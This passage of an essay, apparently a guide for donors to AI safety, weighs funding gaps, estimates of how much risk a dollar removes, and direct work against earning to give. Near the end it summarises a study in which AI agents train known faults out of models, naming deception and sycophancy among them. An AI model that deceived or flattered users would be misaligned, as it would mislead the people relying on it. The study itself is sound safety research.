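A range of 2 to 5 is therefore plausible, and it overlaps with Todd's estimate. But the range comes from an organisation that wants more donors to take its advice. It also applies to opportunities found by professional staff, and Coefficient Giving offers that help to people who give at least $250,000 a year. A gap that the engineer with $100,000 finds by herself may not be as good.

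The claim also dates from October 2025, and Coefficient Giving has greatly increased its own grants since then. The outside donor's advantage has grown if Coefficient Giving now funds weaker projects, but it has shrunk if other donors have already filled the best funding gaps.

### Money made from AI

Much of the new money will come from people who became rich through AI companies, including Anthropic's founders. Critics worry that these donors will pay for technical research that the companies welcome and neglect campaigns to restrict or halt AI development.

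This could happen without bad faith. People who chose to work at Anthropic are likely to believe that researchers can make superintelligent AI safe, and that studying more capable models helps. If they are wrong, their donations will still draw people into technical research and away from politics. Donors who haven't sold their shares also stand to lose money if a law slows the company down.

The OpenAI Foundation has a similar conflict of interest because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's work on AI resilience. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people as parts of that work, which may all be valuable but don't require OpenAI to slow down.

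Anthropic's $20 million for Public First shows that money from an AI company can support regulation, though the company described what it wanted as "flexible regulation", which is far short of a halt. Jaan Tallinn is better evidence that wealth from AI doesn't dictate a donor's views. He invested early in Anthropic, yet his priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. But we can't infer from one exception what thousands of employees will do.

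### Why a gap may not be a bargain

A project may lack money because it isn't very good. If a foundation turned it down for legal reasons, the refusal isn't evidence about its quality. But if experienced grantmakers examined it and weren't impressed, a new donor should take that seriously. She often won't know which happened, though she can ask the organisation which funders turned it down and why. Open Philanthropy's staff said that most of the guesses they heard about the reasons for their refusals were wrong.

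Todd listed right-of-centre policy work as a gap, but a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team disagreed that it lacked money. This person said in late 2024 that other donors had millions of dollars available for it, perhaps tens of millions. The team had searched for years and found only a few projects good enough to recommend. A critic replied that the team didn't know most of the people who could do the work. If the team was right, the field lacked good projects rather than money, and more money for existing groups would have achieved little.

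Advocacy can also backfire. Dickens worries that politicians who champion AI safety might make it a partisan issue or make it look bad. He also worries that the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, may be encouraging an arms race by warning that a rival country could reach advanced AI first. If a dollar of lobbying does three times as much good as a dollar of research when it goes well, but has a one in four chance of doing as much harm instead, it is worth $1.50 of research on average, which doesn't quite make up for the lost tax deduction.

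Finally, other donors may fill the gaps. Todd expected the most pressing gaps to be better covered within a couple of years, and he has been at least partly right. Public First has raised $80 million, Good Ventures has reconsidered some of its exclusions, and Coefficient Giving has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

Some funding gaps will probably remain even if richer donors arrive. The law caps what any one person can give to a candidate, so a billionaire can't replace a few hundred ordinary contributors. An employee of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Dickens that the group's political committee depends on small donors for the same reason, even if the organisation as a whole has plenty of money.

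## How much risk a dollar removes

A gap that the large funders leave open is worth filling only if the work lowers the risk enough for its cost. People who have tried to put a number on this nearly all use the same formula:

expected benefit per dollar = (cut in the probability of catastrophe per dollar) × (value lost in a catastrophe)

Suppose another $1 billion of safety work would lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Each dollar then lowers it by one in a trillion. If eight billion people would die, a dollar saves 0.008 lives in expectation, which comes to $125 per life. That figure is an average over a very small chance that the money prevents extinction and the far more likely outcome that it saves nobody.

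The value lost in an existential catastrophe is easy to estimate if the donor counts only people alive now, but nobody has measured how much a donation reduces the probability of one.

### From eight lives per dollar to $9,200 per year of life

In a 2009 talk at the Singularity Summit, Anna Salamon estimated that research on AI risk saved about eight lives per dollar. She told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, since it contained many simplifications and guesses, and to redo it more carefully if the stakes seemed high. But she said that the bargain looked robust, and that a more gradual arrival of advanced AI might lower the figure about tenfold. Luke Muehlhauser later disagreed that the bargain was robust, and Salamon came to agree with him, though she still thought the benefit was high.

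About 6.8 billion people were alive in 2009, so Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar means each dollar lowered the risk by about 1.2 in a billion. At that rate, $85 million would eliminate a 10% risk. Philanthropists now give AI safety many times that sum every year and the risk remains, so Salamon's figure can only have applied to the first small donations.

Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, was far more cautious. He wanted to know whether reducing extinction risk is still a good buy on a *person-affecting* view, which gives little or no value to bringing new happy people into existence. He assumed:

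- 7.6 billion people, who would lose an average of 32.5 years each if everyone died tomorrow
- a 1% risk of extinction from all causes over the century, or 0.01% in any one year
- a project that costs $1 billion a year and removes a hundredth of that risk

With the rounded inputs, $1 billion buys 247,000 expected life-years. Lewis reports about 330,000, or roughly $3,000 per life-year, but his headline figure is a mean of $9,200 per life-year, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

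The gap probably arises because he let the inputs vary and averaged the resulting costs. If $1 billion is equally likely to save 100,000 life-years or 500,000, the cost is either $10,000 or $2,000 per life-year, and the average of those is $6,000. But the $1 billion saves 300,000 life-years on average, at about $3,300 each. A donor who wants to save as many life-years as possible in expectation should use the lower figure.

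Lewis concluded that even $9,200 compares well with what rich countries pay for extra healthcare, though badly with the best global health charities. He warned that if his estimate of the money's effect was off by a factor of ten, his answer would be too. He also thought his assumptions were conservative by the standards of people who work on these risks. One reader added that the same work would also prevent smaller disasters, such as an engineered pandemic that kills 100 million people, and that this might be worth more than preventing extinction.

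Another reader applied the method to AI alone. They assumed a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and guessed that an extra $1 billion of research would remove a hundredth of that risk. This works out to $125 per life saved. A third reader had helped build a model in which 10,000 researchers, working for ten years, lowered the risk by one percentage point, at a cost of £2 per year of healthy life. In hindsight, this reader thought the cost should have been at least ten to a hundred times higher, and admitted that the assumed cost of each percentage point was "just pulled from the air".

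### A price for 0.01 percentage points

In 2021, users of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed how much the movement should be willing to pay to lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, for example from 3% to 2.99%. One proposal was $100 million to $1 billion.

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, lowering its probability by 0.01 percentage points would save an expected 800,000 of the eight billion people alive today. The proposed price is therefore $125 to $1,250 per life saved. GiveWell estimates that saving a life with malaria nets costs around $5,000.

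But these sums are what somebody would be willing to pay, and they don't show what the money achieves. A homeowner might be willing to pay up to $20,000 to halve the chance of a fire without knowing whether anyone sells such protection. Similarly, a funder could set a limit of $1 billion without knowing whether its next 0.01 points will cost $50 million or $50 billion. One participant in the discussion asked how people were getting their numbers, and cared more about the methods than the answers.

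A donor can limit what she pays by considering what else she could do with the money. If she can save a life with malaria nets for $5,000, she should pay up to $4 billion to save 800,000 lives in expectation. It makes sense to set the limit lower if she expects to find cheaper ways to reduce the risk. The risk in that discussion also included catastrophes that leave people alive, such as a permanent dictatorship, so 800,000 is too high to the extent that the 0.01 points consist of those.

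The 2026 LessWrong estimate is at least about the effect of spending: another $1 billion would lower the probability of an AI takeover by 0.15 points. That works out to $67 million per 0.01 points, less than the lowest price in the forum proposal. The estimate is a guess, but if it's right, funders willing to pay that price should be spending much faster.

### One more researcher

Also in 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania tried to estimate the value of becoming a safety researcher. The student put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.75%, between the 0.38% given by experienced forecasters in a large tournament and the 3% given by experts on the subject. The student also assumed that each doubling of the total safety research to date removes 5% of the risk, although 7% fits the published results better.

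A new graduate would add the equivalent of 1.7 years of an average researcher's work before human-level AI arrived in about 2033, out of roughly 15,000 researcher-years. The student assumed that only 30% of this would be a real addition, because somebody else might have taken the job. Counting 90 billion present and future people, the student estimated that the career was equivalent to donating $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. The figure would fall to about $450,000 a year if only people now alive were counted.

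The 5% came from a comment on a forum, and the student couldn't find any measurement to replace it. A reader objected that the model ignored how safety research could increase the risk by helping companies sell AI. The student suggested adding a 10% chance that a doubling raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it. That would reduce the average benefit by only a fifth, so the objection matters much less than the guess about how much a doubling lowers the risk.

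A rough conversion to dollars makes this estimate comparable with the others. A doubling would require another 15,000 researcher-years, which would cost $3 billion at $200,000 each. It would lower a 0.75% risk by 0.0375 percentage points, so $1 billion would lower the risk by 0.0125 points.

| Estimate | Cut in risk from $1 billion, in percentage points | Cost per life now in being |
|---|---|---|
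| Salamon, 2009 | over 100, which is impossible | $0.13 |
| Safety-culture model, 2011 | over 100, which is impossible | $0.05 |
| Lewis, 2018, all extinction risks | about 0.0001 | about $100,000 |
| Lewis's reader, AI only | 0.1 | $125 |
| LessWrong, 2026 | 0.15 | about $80 |
| Student, 2026 | 0.0125 | $1,000 |

The costs differ by a factor of two million. The number of people at stake hardly changes from row to row, so nearly all the difference comes from guesses about how much the money lowers the risk.

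### Why a large estimate may deserve little weight

Counting future people makes the estimates much larger. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum put the benefit of work on existential risk at one life per $100 on pessimistic assumptions, and at 10³⁶ lives per dollar if people might settle other stars and run human minds on computers. Even if a donor thought the second figure had only a one in a billion chance of being right, it would outweigh everything else she could do.

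Karnofsky criticized this kind of reasoning in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He started with BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. A few excellent reviews might be a fluke, so the site gives them little weight by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scores 3.78, and a beer with a hundred of them scores 4.88.

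A donor can treat an estimate of a charity's value in the same way. She starts with a *prior*, the value she would expect a charity to have before seeing the estimate, and then averages the prior and the estimate. If errors follow a bell curve, she should weight each by one over its variance (the square of its typical error). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky.

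In Karnofsky's example, the donor's prior has an average of 0 and a typical spread of 1, and the estimate is 10. The adjusted value depends on how rough the estimate is:

| Typical error in the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

When a claim has almost no support, its error may be as large as the claim itself. If somebody says an action is worth X, and the typical error is also X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the larger claim ends up with the smaller adjusted value. Karnofsky gave this argument as an answer to Pascal's Mugging.

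He also objected to people who multiply an optimistic estimate by 10% or 1% and call the result conservative. They have no reason to think the discount is the right size. Guy Srinivasan's deductions from the safety-culture model have this weakness.

Karnofsky couldn't say what the right prior for charities was. He thought a rough formula would leave out too much of what he knew, so he preferred to rely openly on his intuition. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, he added that GiveWell had found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost estimates for aid. If figures for ordinary health programmes can be badly wrong, figures for preventing extinction deserve at least as much suspicion.

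A reader named David Barry showed how much depends on the prior. He took an estimate of $100 per life and assumed it described one of the best 5% of charities of its kind. If costs among most of these charities vary by a factor of 10,000, a donor should expect an average one to save a life for about $4,500. If they vary by a factor of only ten, the figure is $260. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust their estimates, but he didn't think a bell curve suited cases like Pascal's Mugging.

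### Whether the adjustment goes too far

Steven Kaas developed Ord's objection in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), a long reply that MIRI paid for. He first warned that the adjustment can count the same doubts twice, because whoever made the estimate may already have lowered it for seeming too good to be true.

Kaas objected mainly to the bell curve. In Karnofsky's example, a true value of 10 is about 10²² times less likely than a true value of 0, so the donor has practically ruled out an excellent charity before she looks at any evidence. Kaas quoted Carl Shulman's observation that vaccinations in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. A donor with a bell-curve prior would have wrongly dismissed that difference as practically impossible.

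Kaas preferred to treat an estimate as either right or worthless. He rounded Salamon's figure to ten cents per life saved and compared it with aid at $1,000 per life. On those numbers, aid is the better choice only if the chance that Salamon was right is less than one in 10,000. He thought few people could justify being that confident she was wrong. Aid compares far worse still if future generations count.

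This argument is weaker when applied to the more recent estimates. If safety work saves a life for $125 and malaria nets do it for $5,000, nets save more lives per dollar in expectation when the chance that the $125 figure is right is below one in 40. If the figure is $1,250, the threshold is one in four. A donor doesn't need an extreme prior to doubt a guess that much. She has to count future people to recover Kaas's margin.

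For example, $5,000 given to the nets saves one life, and at $125 per life the same sum given to AI safety would save 40. If the donor uses a bell-curve prior with an average of 1 and a spread of 1, and thinks the estimate could easily be wrong by 40, the adjusted figure is 1.02 lives, barely better than the nets. If she instead treats the same estimate as an all-or-nothing bet with a 10% chance of being right, she expects to save four lives.

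Kaas also argued that good evidence can overcome a very low prior. Someone who sees a friend's face in a foreign city soon becomes sure it is her, even though the odds against meeting her there were billions to one. Kaas is right, but a donor has no comparably clear evidence that a research programme has lowered the probability of extinction.

Karnofsky replied in the discussion of *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity* that he agreed with the title and always had. He thought the possibility of an enormous benefit neither rules out a charity nor shows that it is a good one. He and Kaas therefore disagreed about less than their titles suggest. Kaas accepted that donors still have to investigate each charity and check that its work isn't harmful, which is what the dispute over the Singularity Institute was about.

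### How many people the future holds

Donors who give weight to future people need to know how many there will be. David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that many leading estimates are far too high. He disputes only the arithmetic, and accepts for the sake of argument that a future life matters as much as a present one.

Thorstad criticizes, among others, a calculation by Nick Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, the future holds about 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad points out that this is the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to be about two in a million per century. Many people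 who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. Bostrom's reduction would therefore require an enormous fall in the risk per century, mostly in centuries that people alive today can do little about.

Thorstad's second objection is that a donor who prevents one catastrophe still leaves humanity exposed to all the others. If the total risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to last only about four more centuries. At ten billion lives per century, that is 40 billion future lives, compared with 100 trillion if humanity were safe for a million years.

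The third objection is about birth rates. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if women come to average 1.66 children, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Higher birth rates or settlements in space would change this, but Thorstad doesn't think donors should assume that humanity will grow as large as it can.

He applied the first two corrections to a published model of a $250 billion programme against biological threats. In one version, which assumes that the total risk is 20% per century and that the programme helps only in this century, the cost per life-year rose from between $31 and $1,600 to between $60,000 and $3.1 million. His benchmark for global health is about $100 per life-year.

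In that version of the model, biological extinction is very unlikely, so removing a hundredth of the risk achieves little. Thorstad didn't do the calculation for AI, but his formula gives a very different result if AI is a large part of the total risk. Suppose AI accounts for 10 of the 20 percentage points of total risk, and the same $250 billion removes a hundredth of AI's share. The cost is then about $50 per life-year, half his benchmark. Nobody knows whether $250 billion would have that effect on AI risk, but the example shows that his corrections don't by themselves make AI safety poor value for money.

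They also make population ethics less important. A future of 20 to 40 billion lives is only about three to five times the number of people now alive, so a donor who accepts Thorstad's figures can start from the $125 to $1,250 range and adjust it modestly. The numbers become astronomical again if the risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there, a possibility Thorstad mostly sets aside. A donor who relies on it has to believe that humanity is in great danger now and will be very safe later.

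### What a whole country should pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) considers spending by society rather than by a single donor. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

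American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, this comes to $5,000 a year, and Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP annually could be justified, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment". In his fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he tried, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $300 billion, nearly 200 times what philanthropists are expected to give AI safety nonprofits in 2026.

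Jones's result supports public spending much more strongly than it supports donations. If the government values a life at $10 million, lowering the risk to 340 million Americans by 0.01 percentage points is worth $340 billion to it. A philanthropist who can save lives elsewhere for $5,000 each should pay no more than $4 billion for the same reduction, even though she counts everyone on Earth. A safety programme that costs $50 billion for each 0.01 points would be a bargain for the government but a poor use of her money.

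*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports an even larger willingness to pay. It finds that if the risk is near 1%, at the bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates, society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. This figure assumes that the payment removes the risk entirely. The paper's conclusion that the world spends far too little on safety research may well be right, but it follows from this figure only if more research would remove much of the risk.

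In his slides for *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York praised Jones for taking on an important question without good data, and noted the huge uncertainty about the inputs. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones and others assume a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking whether it would have any reason to. If such an AI often did better by cooperating with humans, the risk would be lower, and so would the value of each dollar spent on reducing it.

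### When the next dollar does less

A figure for the next dollar also goes out of date as the field grows. A common way to model this is

benefit = k ln(M)

where M is the total amount spent, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is a constant that reflects how much the work can achieve. The benefit of the next dollar is then k/M. If the field has ten times as much money, the next dollar does a tenth as much good. Every doubling of M adds the same benefit, so the student's 5% per doubling is nearly the same assumption.

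The Singularity Institute had a budget of $541,080 in 2009. If that was roughly the whole field's spending, and philanthropists give $1.6 billion in 2026, M has grown about 3,000-fold. Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar would then fall to one life per $370. That is within the forum's range of $125 to $1,250, but this is weak confirmation because the new figure combines a guess with an assumed curve.

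There are two reasons to expect something like this curve. The first is that funders tend to pay for the best projects first, which leaves weaker ones for later. The second is that nobody knows how hard the problem is. Suppose that solving it will cost between $1 million and $1 trillion, and that the cost is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold ranges in between ($1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and so on). Spending $10 million then gives a one in six chance of success, and raising that to two in six takes another $90 million.

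These are arguments about the shape of the curve, which nobody has measured. To measure it, researchers would have to know how the probability of catastrophe changes with spending. But extinction happens at most once, and they can't rerun history with half the money. They can count papers or trained researchers, but they would still have to guess how much each one lowers the risk.

The value of k may change too. Coefficient Giving's technical team more than tripled its grants and thought its impact per dollar stayed about the same. If the curve had stayed fixed and M had grown as fast as the grants, impact per dollar should have fallen by about two-thirds. Newer AI models may give researchers more useful things to study, which would raise k while M was growing. The curve also fails for very small sums, because a research group that needs $2 million to start may achieve nothing with $50,000.

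If the curve is roughly right, money alone can reduce the risk only so far. The LessWrong estimate of 0.15 points for the next $1 billion, at spending of $1.6 billion a year, implies that each doubling of the annual budget removes about 0.17 points. Removing ten points would take 60 doublings, which would require more money than exists. A large reduction would have to come from something that raises k, such as a better research idea or a law that makes companies use the techniques researchers have already found.

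Each kind of safety work presumably has its own curve. If one kind receives $10 million a year and another receives $1 billion, the next dollar does a hundred times as much good in the first, provided that k is the same for both. But funders may have neglected the first because its k is a hundred times smaller, in which case the next dollar does equal good in either. A donor can find out roughly how much each kind of work receives, but to estimate k she has to know the work well or rely on somebody who does.

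## How many donated dollars a year of direct work is worth

Someone choosing between working for an AI safety organisation and donating to it can compare the two without knowing how much risk a dollar removes, because that unknown affects both options equally. Her work's *donation-equivalent* is the smallest sum the organisation would accept in place of it.

Let v be the value of a year of her work in donated dollars, s what it costs to employ her for that year, including overheads, and D how much more she would donate each year if she earned to give than if she worked at a nonprofit.

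### If the post would stay empty

Suppose the organisation has no other suitable candidate. If she takes the job, it gets work worth v but spends s, which it could have used for something else. If she donates instead, it gets D and keeps s. Direct work therefore does more good when

v − s > D

Suppose a software engineer could donate $150,000 a year and would cost $200,000 a year to employ. Taking the job is better than donating only if her work is worth more than $350,000 a year to the organisation. If it is worth $400,000, taking the job is better by $50,000 a year.

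Paying her more than she needs hardly changes this. If the organisation pays her an extra $30,000, s goes up by $30,000, but she can give the extra back, so the only difference is the tax on it.

Where she would donate matters much more. If she finds a gap left by the large funders where a dollar does twice as much good as it would at the organisation that wants to hire her, her $150,000 counts as $300,000. Her work then has to be worth more than $500,000.

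### If somebody else would take it

Often the organisation has a runner-up who would do the job at the same cost. It spends s either way, so s drops out of the comparison. Let r be the value of the runner-up's work, and let a be the value, after costs, of whatever the runner-up does instead. Direct work now does more good when

v − r + a > D

If r is $600,000 and a is $100,000, the engineer's work has to be worth more than $650,000. Suppose it is worth $640,000. She is excellent at the job, and her work is worth over three times what the organisation pays for it. But she should donate because of *replaceability*: the runner-up would have done nearly as well, so she adds only $140,000 by taking the job.

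The runner-up may also replace someone, which makes *a*, the value he adds elsewhere, smaller than it looks. Suppose he takes a job at a second nonprofit, where his work is worth $500,000, and the person he beats would have produced $450,000. That person goes back to writing software and donates $50,000 a year. If both candidates would have cost the second nonprofit the same, *a* is $500,000 − $450,000 + $50,000, or $100,000, rather than the full $500,000.

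The engineer usually won't know whether the post would stay empty without her. Suppose her work is worth $500,000, and the only other candidate would do work worth $450,000 in the job and no safety work elsewhere. She adds $300,000 if he would have refused the job and $50,000 if he would have accepted. She should take the job if she thinks the chance that he would refuse is above 40%. The employer can probably guess this better than she can, so it's worth asking.

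### What employers say a hire is worth

In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders of effective altruist organisations about the value of their recent hires. The leaders came from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, but also from groups working on animal welfare and global health, so the answers aren't specific to AI safety.

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) had 38 respondents, a response rate of 86%. 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) had 37, about two-thirds of those invited, and 26 or 27 of them answered the questions about hires. One question in 2018 was how much money respondents would need today to be indifferent about a typical recent hire "having to stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years".

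| Recent hire | Year | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 2017 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Junior | 2018 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $3.2 million |
| Senior | 2017 | $500,000 | $1 million | $19 million |
| Senior | 2018 | $380,000 | $3 million | $20 million |

Junior staff included research assistants and web developers, and senior staff included chief executives and directors of research. The average figure for senior staff in 2018 was $7.4 million, well over twice the median, because nine of the 27 respondents named $10 million or more.

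An organisation that loses an employee also saves their salary. If the respondents allowed for that, their answers are estimates of v − s over three years, and the engineer can compare them with her donations. The 2018 medians come to $150,000 a year for a junior hire and $1 million a year for a senior one. On those figures, her donations would do as much good as a typical junior employee's work, and far less than a typical senior employee's.

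In 2018, 18 people also answered a question about how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add to the community somebody who could get a technical safety research job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median answer was $2.5 million, which the engineer would take almost 17 years to donate. But the respondents may have had very different ideas of what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have imagined it cutting that year's grants to similar work, and others its last global health grants, decades later.

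### Why the answers may be too high

80,000 Hours told readers that these numbers shouldn't change their plans much. In *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), it explained why the numbers might be so high.

Most respondents seem to have spent only a couple of minutes on the question, and they could name a large sum without having to pay it. A manager can easily picture losing a colleague, but it takes longer to think of everything $3 million would pay for. The question was also about somebody the organisation had already found, tested and trained. A new applicant is worth less, because the employer must spend months on this and may then find that the person doesn't suit the job.

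The survey question's wording also caused problems. A reader commenting on *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* pointed out that three years without working for anyone could wreck most of a person's career. Respondents who read the question that way were pricing much more than three years of work. The same reader asked whether the survey had allowed for the fact that people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. 80,000 Hours agreed that the leaders would have answered differently if the money had come out of their own budgets.

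The most important objection for a donor is that some organisations can raise money easily. If another $1 million is of little use to an organisation, its leader will ask for an enormous sum in exchange for an employee. That sum mostly reflects how little the organisation needs money. Since the engineer can donate to a project that is short of funds instead, the sum is a poor reason for her to take a job at the organisation.

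A separate problem is that people used the figures to estimate the value of the next hire. A "typical recent hire" is an average of the people an organisation chose, and the next applicant may be worse.

To show that a high figure isn't absurd, 80,000 Hours gave the example of GiveWell, which had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year, or $4 million per employee. This average doesn't show what a 26th employee would add. If she made GiveWell's recommendations 2% better, she would add about $2 million a year, many times her salary, but whether a typical hire does that is a guess.

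Small differences between candidates can also matter a lot, because even a poor employee takes up a manager's time. In another of 80,000 Hours' examples, three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, but each would use $100,000 of management time, so their net values are $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces only 36% more than the second but has five times the net value. An organisation could therefore value its staff highly and still reject people who look nearly as good.

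These replies make it believable that a year of work by some senior staff is worth several hundred thousand dollars. They don't justify the multimillion-dollar averages, and 80,000 Hours itself thinks mistakes probably pushed the answers up. In the 2017 survey, leaders also estimated how much more good they could do with twice the funding or twice as many good applicants. The median answers were 28% for funding and 40% for applicants, which suggests they wanted people more than money, but by a much smaller margin than the dollar figures imply.

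### The first choice and the second

80,000 Hours drafted a better question, in which a genie offers the employer either a new applicant or a sum of money for any organisations the employer names. The new applicant would be better than the next-best applicant by as much as the last hire seemed to be. This question measures the advantage over the runner-up and lets the money go wherever it would do the most good, as the engineer's donations would.

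The published results of the 2019 leaders' survey put no dollar value on a hire. The newest measure seems to be Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, which had 25 respondents, again from effective altruism in general. Rethink Priorities asked separately about losing the preferred candidate to the runner-up and about leaving the post empty. These were the average answers:

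| | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---|---|
| First choice rather than second | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| First choice rather than nobody | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

For both kinds of post, hiring the first choice instead of the runner-up is worth about a third as much as hiring the first choice instead of leaving the post unfilled. If somebody else would fill the post, a donor who used the larger figure would overstate the value of taking the job about threefold, unless the runner-up went on to do useful work elsewhere.

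The figure for first choice over second is easier to interpret than the figure for an empty post, because the salary cancels out. For the empty post, we can't tell whether respondents subtracted the salary they would save. If they didn't, subtracting it lowers the junior figure to about $72,000 for someone who costs $200,000 a year.

Rethink Priorities also didn't say how long a period the answers should cover. If the respondents were thinking of one year, and the runner-up wouldn't do other safety work, the engineer's $150,000 donation would be worth more than a typical junior post, but a senior post would be worth about three times her donation. If they were thinking of three years, a senior post would be worth about $152,000 a year, roughly the same as her donation.

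The estimates also warrant caution because respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, some found these questions too difficult, and answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The averages are also higher than a typical respondent's answer. The median value of a junior runner-up was only $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might barely cover the cost of hiring one. If so, an organisation may be right to leave a junior post empty if its first choice turns the job down.

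A junior employee may also do most of her good later, in more senior jobs. Respondents estimated that someone like their typical hire was worth about five times as much to the wider community over a lifetime as to the organisation hiring her. A junior job is therefore more attractive than its first-year value suggests, provided that she stays in the field and improves. The engineer's donations may also grow, so she should compare the two options over her whole career.

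Stein-Perlman's figure of $10 million a year for an exceptional researcher is newer, but it is his own estimate. No employer was offering to give up that much for a particular person.

### Why employers don't simply pay more

If a senior employee is worth $1 million a year more than she costs, her employer should apparently raise salaries until it fills its vacancies or uses up the gain. The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2017 gave several reasons for not raising salaries that far.

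Some doubted that money would help. One said that the qualified people "just don't really exist", and another that the hard part was training people and coming to trust them. A third thought the most suitable candidates were also the most altruistic, and so not very interested in pay. Others could hire, but their institutions limited salaries. Several worried about fairness to existing staff, and one thought high salaries would look bad to donors.

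The most useful answer came from a leader who guessed that a 50% pay rise would be decisive for one candidate in ten. But the organisation would probably want to raise everyone's pay, which would increase its total costs by about 30%.

Suppose an organisation employs ten people at a cost of $200,000 each. To hire an eleventh, it has to raise everyone's pay, so that each person costs $260,000. Its total bill goes from $2 million to $2.86 million. The extra employee has in effect cost $860,000, though she is paid the same as everyone else. The organisation could sensibly refuse to raise pay even if her work was worth $800,000.

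This explains how v can stay far above s even when everyone acts sensibly. But the same leader thought that better pay might make the existing staff 5% to 10% more productive. If the ten employees' work is worth $800,000 each, a 5% improvement adds $400,000, which makes the pay rise worth its cost after all. Leaders who valued a recent hire at several million dollars but still kept salaries low must have expected a smaller gain from raising pay, or not fully believed their own figures.

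The engineer can't work out v from an advertised salary, because even a generous pay rise takes years to produce more experienced researchers.

### Buying research from AI agents

AI agents may let a donor buy some kinds of research without finding a person to do it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents could reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth).

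Five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train the fault out of a small model, trained the model for about half an hour, and received a score based on several public tests. It could see how the other agents' methods had done and kept trying for up to 48 hours. It couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a more capable model. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to larger models and to tests the agents hadn't trained for.

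Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety and gave each of them up to eight hours to devise a method. The participants covered seven of the faults. For all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, plus the computing power for training, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

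The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers submitted their ideas without testing them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably owed something to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. Two of the three have ties to Anthropic, which sells the model. A fairer test of human guidance gave a similar result, though. The 30 groups of agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than the 30 that chose their own direction.

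At $4 an hour, the engineer's $150,000 would keep four agents running all year, or pay for about 150 full runs of the kind in the study. But she would soon run out of faults that researchers know how to measure. Somebody has to notice a new kind of fault, decide it matters and build a reliable test for it before the agents have anything to improve. Chen and colleagues also suggest that people choose or build the tests and then refine what the agents find.

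AI companies may also do this work without donations. In a further experiment, a Claude model spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8 and brought its safety score, which covers only the ten faults, to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. The method is cheap enough that a company has little reason to wait for a philanthropist to pay for it, so a donation for such work could add almost nothing to what the company would do anyway.

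The decision rule can treat the agent as the runner-up. Since the agent and the engineer cost different amounts, direct work now does more good when

v − s − (r − c) + a > D

where c is the cost of running the agent. One agent running all year costs about $35,000. If it could do everything the engineer would do, v and r would be equal, and hiring her would waste $165,000 a year. She should then donate or look for different work. A person who designs the tests is in the opposite position, because each good test gives cheap agents something useful to do, which makes her work more valuable.

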